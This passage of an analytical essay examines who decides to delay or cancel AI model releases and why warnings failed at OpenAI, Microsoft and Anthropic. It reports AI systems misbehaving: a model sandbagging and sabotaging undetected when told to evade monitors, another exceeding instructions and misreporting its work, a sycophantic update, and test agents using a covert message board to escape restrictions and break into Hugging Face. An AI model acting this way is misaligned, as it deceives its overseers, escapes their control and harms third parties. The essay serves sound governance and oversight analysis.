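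Ethics committees also see many more proposals than AI safety committees do. The average Australian ethics committee considered 75 in 2024, and a hospital can easily do without one study. If an AI company had five major releases a year and its safety committee refused between 1% and 4% of them, it would refuse one every five to twenty years. We could therefore learn very little about the committee from a few years without a refusal. The delays and requests for more data that Kolter described at OpenAI resemble ethics committees' demands for changes, which are far more common than refusals.

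The data monitoring committee would be harder to copy. A trial compares deaths in two similar groups, but a released model has no control group, and criminals don't report how much it helped them. An AI company also sees its test results first and can prepare its arguments before any committee meets. It could give up some of this advantage by letting outsiders keep a secret set of tests and agreeing in advance which scores would stop a release. Its staff would still know far more about the model than Pfizer's managers knew about the deaths in their trial.

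Universities have reason to obey their IRBs because the government can suspend their research. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study that an IRB at Johns Hopkins University had approved. The following month the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. By contrast, if OpenAI defied its Safety and Security Committee, the attorneys general would probably have to go to court.

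## Releases that AI labs delayed, restricted or cancelled

AI companies have delayed, restricted or cancelled at least five models since July 2025, but they have rarely revealed who made the decision. The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose chair testified that it had formally requested two delays. In the two best-documented cases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI found problems in its own tests and announced each decision without saying who made it.

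### The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested

According to Not For Private Gain, SSC chair Zico Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested" two delays and had delayed a model "many other times" by asking for more data before its "final review". He said nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on Thursday, and on Monday the committee asks whether the model's safeguards still work when a user spreads a dangerous request over several conversations. The testers need a week to find out, so the launch slips, although no director has voted against it. This happens only if OpenAI waits for the committee to finish, and Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that it does, at least for some models. A launch may therefore need the committee's consent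 in practice, whatever the unpublished contract requires.

Kolter's use of the word "requested" makes the committee's power harder to judge. If the company always grants the committee's requests, they hold back a model as effectively as orders would. But managers who accept a two-week delay might resist a six-month one, and the committee has not yet had to show how it would respond.

Kolter also had reasons to present the committee as effective. He was describing his own work, and showing that the nonprofit could restrain the business helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's accusation that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. But he was testifying in court about specific events, and OpenAI's internal records could contradict him if he was wrong.

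Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee used these powers. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them before release. The committee gained the power to delay releases in September 2024, so it probably made both requests in the 20 months before Kolter testified. OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models came after his testimony, so neither request can have concerned them.

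OpenAI may have to reveal more, because its agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to disclose when and how the committee had required safeguards or held back a model.

### GPT-6 Astra's four-week delay

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the summer of 2026, for different reasons. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. OpenAI reported on 18 August that staff then checked each job before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of this first slowdown and also stopped some of Astra's training.

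The second slowdown was a response to Astra itself. In early August, OpenAI's tests showed that the model had become much better at programming and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, and it announced this the next day. It decided to restrict work on the model within days of the tests. Supporters of embedded safety teams would expect this speed, because the testers did not have to wait for part-time directors to meet.

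Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Under its rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, should have decided what to do. Altman defended the slowdown on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outstripping its safety work. His post shows that he supported the decision but not whether it was his idea.

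The slowdown was partial, since work that met the new security requirements continued. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back, and six days later it released Astra. The release did not depend on the restart, because the large runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, according to its announcement of 1 September. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

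During these weeks OpenAI also introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which an Astra model must pass before employees can use it as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use before more of the company gets access. A model that has not passed stays unavailable by default, but whoever sets the pass mark, or can waive it, still makes the final decision.

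A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, and US officials then reviewed Astra before its release. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review was voluntary, so OpenAI did not need the government's permission to launch.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

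OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days, but without its most advanced hacking functions. The actual delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days, because OpenAI had not published a launch date.

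OpenAI did not say which person or body approved the release, either in its 1 September announcement or in the *Safety overview* (2026) it published with the model. The SSC had the power to halt the launch, so it must at least have let the launch go ahead. OpenAI did not say in either document whether the committee voted or asked for changes.

Whoever approved Astra's release accepted that it was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI called this trend serious but released the model anyway, pointing out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

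It soon became less clear that the improvement extended beyond OpenAI's tests. On 9 September OpenAI amended the system card to warn that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported simulated attacks by Astra, which included creating fake identities to deceive software developers and putting malicious code into their projects, as Jackson describes. The two sets of results can both be right because the tests used different situations, but OpenAI had ended the delay partly because of tests in which Astra never attacked.

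### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help, in both ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed this to Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

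OpenAI shelved a new model that fell short on staying within its instructions and truthfully reporting what it had done, although it was less lazy than its predecessor, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model also failed to check back with users for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). For instance, a user might ask such a model to correct one figure in a spreadsheet, and it might rewrite three other sheets and report that it had changed only the figure.

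OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not treat deception as a separate category of danger. But on 1 September OpenAI had argued that a model as good at hacking as Astra needed a very high standard of alignment, because it could cause harm even without a malicious user. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify releasing a successor that was more deceptive and more willing to exceed its instructions.

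This is the clearest public case of a lab cancelling a planned release because of safety tests, but OpenAI has not said whether Altman, Jain, the SAG or the SSC made the decision. Jain gave the public explanation, which suggests that the safety staff's findings influenced the decision. But a chief executive who decided alone might also have asked the head of safety to explain it.

The cancellation was embarrassing for OpenAI because it came the day before the company's developer conference. But OpenAI still had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. It also planned to build future versions on GPT-6.1's base model, so most of the money it had spent on that base model was not wasted.

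The model's flaws, such as lying about its work, would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. OpenAI faced a harder choice with GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking skills made it both more dangerous and more useful to security teams. It delayed that model and restricted access to it. Cancelling a model that customers wanted would be stronger evidence of a company's commitment to safety.

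### The delayed open-weight model and a shelved feature

On 12 July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model in years, Altman announced that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He said he did not know how long this would take. It was the second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Altman's main argument was that nobody could take the weights back once OpenAI had published them.

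Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. According to unnamed sources cited by Analytics Insight, OpenAI also wanted to build a recent research breakthrough into the model. On the day of Altman's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests, according to Samaa TV. Competition from Kimi K2 could have encouraged OpenAI either to improve its model before release or to release it sooner.

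OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, about three weeks later than planned. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to simulate what a criminal could do with the weights. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" threshold, the lower of the two in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI did not identify who first decided that a delay was necessary. The larger model could be one of the two models that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally delayed, since the committee already had the power to delay releases, but nobody has confirmed this.

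An advisory board may have helped stop another OpenAI product, a feature that would have allowed sexual content for verified adults. OpenAI planned to launch it in December 2025, then postponed it several times and finally shelved it. The advisers had warned about users' unhealthy attachment to the AI and about child safety, according to the website Circlo. They had no known veto. The feature also had technical problems, so it is unclear whether their objections were decisive or only made the feature easier to drop.

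### Anthropic's restricted model and postponed training run

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of delaying it, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. Such a restriction gives defenders time to repair flaws before criminals have a similar tool, and lets the company put its model to use in the meantime.

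Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. Public accounts attribute the April restriction to Anthropic as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive or someone else made the final decision.

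Anthropic was more reluctant to stop training. It had promised to pause the training of models that became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful ones continued. In mid-August, a few days before OpenAI described its own training pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, Axios reported.

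Three and a half months later, Anthropic did delay pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had pushed it back by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

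The training delay is tied to a date, which could arrive before the security work is finished, although the words "at least" allow Anthropic to extend the delay. The release pause can last as long as necessary, but Anthropic itself judges when its filters are good enough to end it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its staff can still make many of the discoveries that later models will need.

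Nobody can check this estimate, because we can't observe what would have happened without the delay. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well Anthropic has prepared for them. If engineers use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that could have let thieves steal the model, the delay will be worth far more than three days.

### Who stopped what

The table lists the cases that involve models or training. "Unclear" means that the company has not publicly identified who was responsible, or that public accounts are inconclusive.

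| Case | Trigger | Who raised it | Who decided | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests before an irreversible release | Unclear | Unclear; Altman announced it | About three weeks | More tests, then release on 5 August 2025 |
| Two OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Unclear | SSC | SSC requested the delays; nobody pushed back | Unclear | Unclear |
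| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leap in hacking ability | Unclear | Anthropic; person or body unclear | About two months until a similar model's general release | New safeguards in Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Unclear | Two weeks for the latest models; longer for the largest run | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
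| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | OpenAI's testers and expert assessors | Unclear | 27 days from announcement to release | Stronger safeguards and restricted access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | Internal safety and alignment tests | Unclear; the head of safety systems explained it | Cancelled | OpenAI moved on to later versions |
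| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Wish to improve security and alignment | Unclear | Unclear; Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | Pretraining due to start in January 2027 |

The SSC is the only safety body that clearly started a delay, and outsiders know almost nothing else about the models it held back. They know much more about the dangers that stopped the two Astra models, but they don't know who made the decisions.

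### Why the public record is incomplete

Companies mostly choose which delays to announce. The public learned of the SSC's requests because Kolter had to testify, and a newspaper broke the news about GPT-6.1. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has never publicly named that model. Companies may have abandoned other models without telling anyone.

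The cases that companies announce are probably not typical. A company benefits from publicising a delay that makes it look responsible, and has less reason to mention one that exposed a dispute between its directors and managers. The announcements may therefore make management look more willing to slow down, and committees less active, than they are. They also leave out every release that a tester wanted to delay and an executive pushed through.

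Some delays suit the company commercially. A delay could give it time to improve a product, or prevent an embarrassing failure shortly before it sells shares to the public. In the case of GPT-6.1, Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The explanation Jackson expected from critics, that the cancellation was an attempt to make OpenAI's technology look excitingly powerful, is therefore not very convincing.

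OpenAI may also have paused in August to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. If so, employees had some power over the decision even though none of them had a veto. That power would depend on how hard they were to replace, and would apply only to dangers that many of them considered serious enough to resign over.

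Management may also withdraw a model because it expects the safety committee to refuse it. In a hypothetical example, ten of a company's models would fail the committee's review. Managers predict eight of these failures and withdraw those models before the committee meets, and the committee refuses the other two. Outsiders would credit management with stopping eight models and the committee with two. But if managers would have withdrawn only three of the eight without a committee, the committee prevented seven dangerous releases, counting the two it refused and the five that managers withdrew because of it.

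OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 for this reason, or because its managers didn't want to sell the model anyway. Internal documents from before 28 September, which the attorneys general could request, could help settle the question. If managers discussed how the SSC would react to the test results, the committee probably influenced the decision even if it never voted. If nobody mentioned the committee, its influence was probably small.

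## Warnings that failed to stop a test or a release

A warning can fail because nobody consults the body that could object, because staff see a sign of danger but don't recognise it, or because the people in charge hear the warning but go ahead because something else seems more important. Strengthening a committee won't help much if nobody consults it, and a safety team that is willing to speak up still has to understand what it has seen.

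The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, because of Musk's lawsuit and the company's published accounts of its own mistakes. Whether a different arrangement would have changed these events is a matter of judgement.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product, as Microsoft (2023) explained in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit.

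For each review, staff documented the model's risks and what they had done to reduce them, including the results of simulated attacks. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft later ran its own review of the safeguards in the finished product.

A board shared by two companies should be harder for either one to reorganise or dissolve. Microsoft's description of the board covers when a review starts and what the board reads, but not whether it could refuse a release or who could overrule it. The board also relied on each company to submit its models.

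### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated the model. The test helped lead OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected to the precedent because she wanted the company to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful.

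Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of the test by chance when an employee asked her, as she left a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a *New Yorker* investigation quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the company had more or less ignored the breach.

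It is unclear how much OpenAI knew beforehand. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising the investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. Both claims about OpenAI could be true if the advice came from staff who never heard that Microsoft had disregarded it.

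Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In 2023, according to Semafor, Microsoft had said that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. That may well be how the tests began, but Microsoft did not mention in that statement that they later involved GPT-4.

OpenAI's lawyers responded to Campbell's testimony by comparing OpenAI with Musk's company, xAI. Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's in her "speculative opinion". The comparison is a fair point against Musk, but it is irrelevant to whether Microsoft and OpenAI followed the rules they had agreed on.

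In this case the board had no chance to refuse. A veto would probably have made no difference, because Microsoft could have bypassed a veto as easily as a review. A technical lock would have been more likely to work. If Microsoft's engineers had been unable to connect a new model to Bing until the board released a key, several people would have had to act deliberately to skip the review.

A direct reporting line from staff to directors would probably also have helped, though only after the test had begun. The directors instead depended on an employee speaking to McCauley in a corridor. A rule requiring staff to report any skipped review to the directors within a day might have let them end the test early.

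Microsoft also publicly launched Bing Chat in February 2023 although OpenAI had reportedly warned it not to rush, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within about a week, Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation because the chatbot went wrong in long ones. Microsoft has said it put the product through many rounds of testing before the limited preview. OpenAI, as the supplier, apparently could not make Microsoft follow its advice.

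### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

Twice more, according to people who were there, Altman gave colleagues a wrong account of what the safety review required or had approved.

In late 2022, Sam Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documents instead of accepting a summary and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. She needed no new powers to discover this.

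The second dispute came up at the trial in May 2026, in a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board, AI Directory reported.

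Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

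If both accounts concern the same model, they cannot both be right about the outcome. Murati's account, in which the attempt to skip the review failed, is the better evidence because she was describing under oath something she had done herself, while Molo was asking an expert to assume facts he still had to prove.

Murati's testimony also does not establish that Altman lied on purpose, since he could have misunderstood or misremembered what a lawyer told him. She said that her problem with him was "not about safety" but about the chaos he caused by telling different people different things. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* recounts that she supported his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal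 a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), but this did not address Murati's account of the review.

The board was almost not consulted, but one senior executive prevented that by checking the chief executive's account of the legal advice. A more junior employee might not have dared to question it. The most useful change would probably have been the small step of recognizing an exemption from review only if the lawyers sent it to the board in writing, with their reasons. The chief executive would then no longer relay the lawyers' interpretation to the people who apply the rule.

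### An update that flattered users

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, was the subject of two warnings about a year apart.

Before OpenAI launched a model in May 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already chosen the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter described this pressure in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before testing began, so the testers had little reason to believe that a bad result would delay the launch.

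The second warning concerned an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The company began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This could harm someone who was thinking of stopping their medication, for example.

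OpenAI explained the decision in early May. Its automated tests of the update had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the favourable test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

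The trial results could not have shown whether the model was too flattering, because a trial that measures whether users like a model's answers will tend to give a flattering model a better score. The flattery may even have improved the result. OpenAI thought the training had a similar weakness, because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The testers' impression was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on the model pleasing users.

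OpenAI heard this warning but decided that other considerations outweighed it. It might have given the warning more weight if the testers had been able to name the problem. OpenAI's changes addressed both difficulties. It promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's behaviour is consistent with the first promise.

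A stronger board committee would probably not have stopped the update. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could already delay releases in April 2025, but its briefings covered major releases, and OpenAI regarded this update as a fairly subtle change to an existing product. Testers with the right to delay a release briefly would have had a better chance of stopping it.

Suppose testers feel uneasy about ten updates a year, and three turn out to be harmful. A veto based on unease alone would also block the seven good ones. If the testers could instead hold each update for three days while someone wrote a test for their concern, the company would delay launches by a total of 30 days over the year and have a reasonable chance of catching the three bad updates. For GPT-4o, three days might have been enough to ask the model to judge a few hundred foolish plans and count how many it praised.

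### The well-being council and sexual content

In October 2025 OpenAI appointed eight outside specialists to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which would advise it on healthy use of its products. OpenAI remained responsible for the decisions. On the day it introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, so the plan was already public when the council began its formal work.

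The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously opposed the plan when they met the company in January. Among other things, they worried that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI postponed the launch again before shelving the feature.

The feature's technical problems make it hard to tell whether the council persuaded OpenAI. But if those problems had not delayed the launch planned for December, the council's objection in January would have come after it.

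A binding vote would probably have ended the project a couple of months earlier, but this would have made little difference to users, who never received the feature. The timing of the council's advice was a greater weakness than its lack of a binding vote. If Altman had needed the council's opinion before announcing the plan, the company could have changed its mind without retreating in public. A direct line to the SSC might also have helped, since its chair, Zico Kolter, counts harm to users' mental health among the committee's concerns.

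### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began as an OpenAI test in July 2026 of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do.

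That choice is defensible, because testing a heavily restricted model would underestimate the danger. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests without spoiling the results. It already had systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

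The first human warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate without permission. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. This information did not reach the people who would need it in July.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to one of the hacking tests and found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test would naturally do things that looked like hacking.

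The test went on for another week, until the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The restart is the hardest decision to defend, although the people responsible thought they had fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. They therefore treated the episode as a security flaw in one service. If they had known that agents had been working together for weeks to get around their restrictions, they would have had reason to ask whether the same agents would look for another way out, which the agents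 had found by 8 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents in OpenAI's tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the tests, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the attack, nine days after it began. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July.

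The delay was partly understandable, because few companies would read about a break-in and suspect their own test. But OpenAI had recently repaired a service that its agents had taken over, and some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May. Someone with all of this information could have made the connection on 16 July.

Most of these failures came from not recognising a signal. The exception may be 27 June, when staff understood much of what was happening and still judged that the test could continue. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable", and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". It notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also got into other organisations' systems, but that only OpenAI's staff had found early signs of the problem.

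OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its public summary says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. The technical report it published the same day uses the milder "could have". The company is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings.

Outsiders have little independent evidence on that question. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore could not examine what staff did in May and June or on 5 July. The public record of those decisions comes mainly from what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

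### The safety committee's part in the incident

It is still not public whether the SSC heard about any of the warnings before the attack. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what it told the committee about each problem and what the committee did in response.

The committee's role after the incident is clearer. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that the SSC would oversee the investigation and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effect on research. A week later, OpenAI said it would take the completed review to both the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The technical report confirms that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety reviews, but it does not describe anything the committee demanded or rejected.

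A committee with more power over releases would almost certainly not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not releasing anything and the committee would have had no release decision to make about the main model. Power over internal tests would have been more relevant, but part-time directors could hardly have responded to an alarm on a Saturday in June.

A more powerful team would probably not have stopped the test on 27 June either, because the staff on call advised that it could continue. They needed a rule that treated unauthorised communication between agents as a reason to stop, whatever they thought of the danger.

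OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts comes close to this. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had given the alarm the highest rating. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

A direct reporting line, even one that did not lead to the board, would probably have made the biggest difference. If the team that saw the message board in May had reported it to the people who handled the compromise on 5 July, the leaders would have been much less likely to restart the tests after two days. The leaders had the formal authority to keep the tests closed but lacked the information that would have made them want to.

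The committee could have helped at that point if OpenAI had been required to tell directors about any serious loss of control over a model and get their approval to restart. Someone with no stake in the test results would then have had a reason to ask what else staff had noticed since May. Two days was enough time to call Kolter. OpenAI's new response plan is meant to settle who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart matters more, because OpenAI did stop after the compromise in July but restarted too soon.
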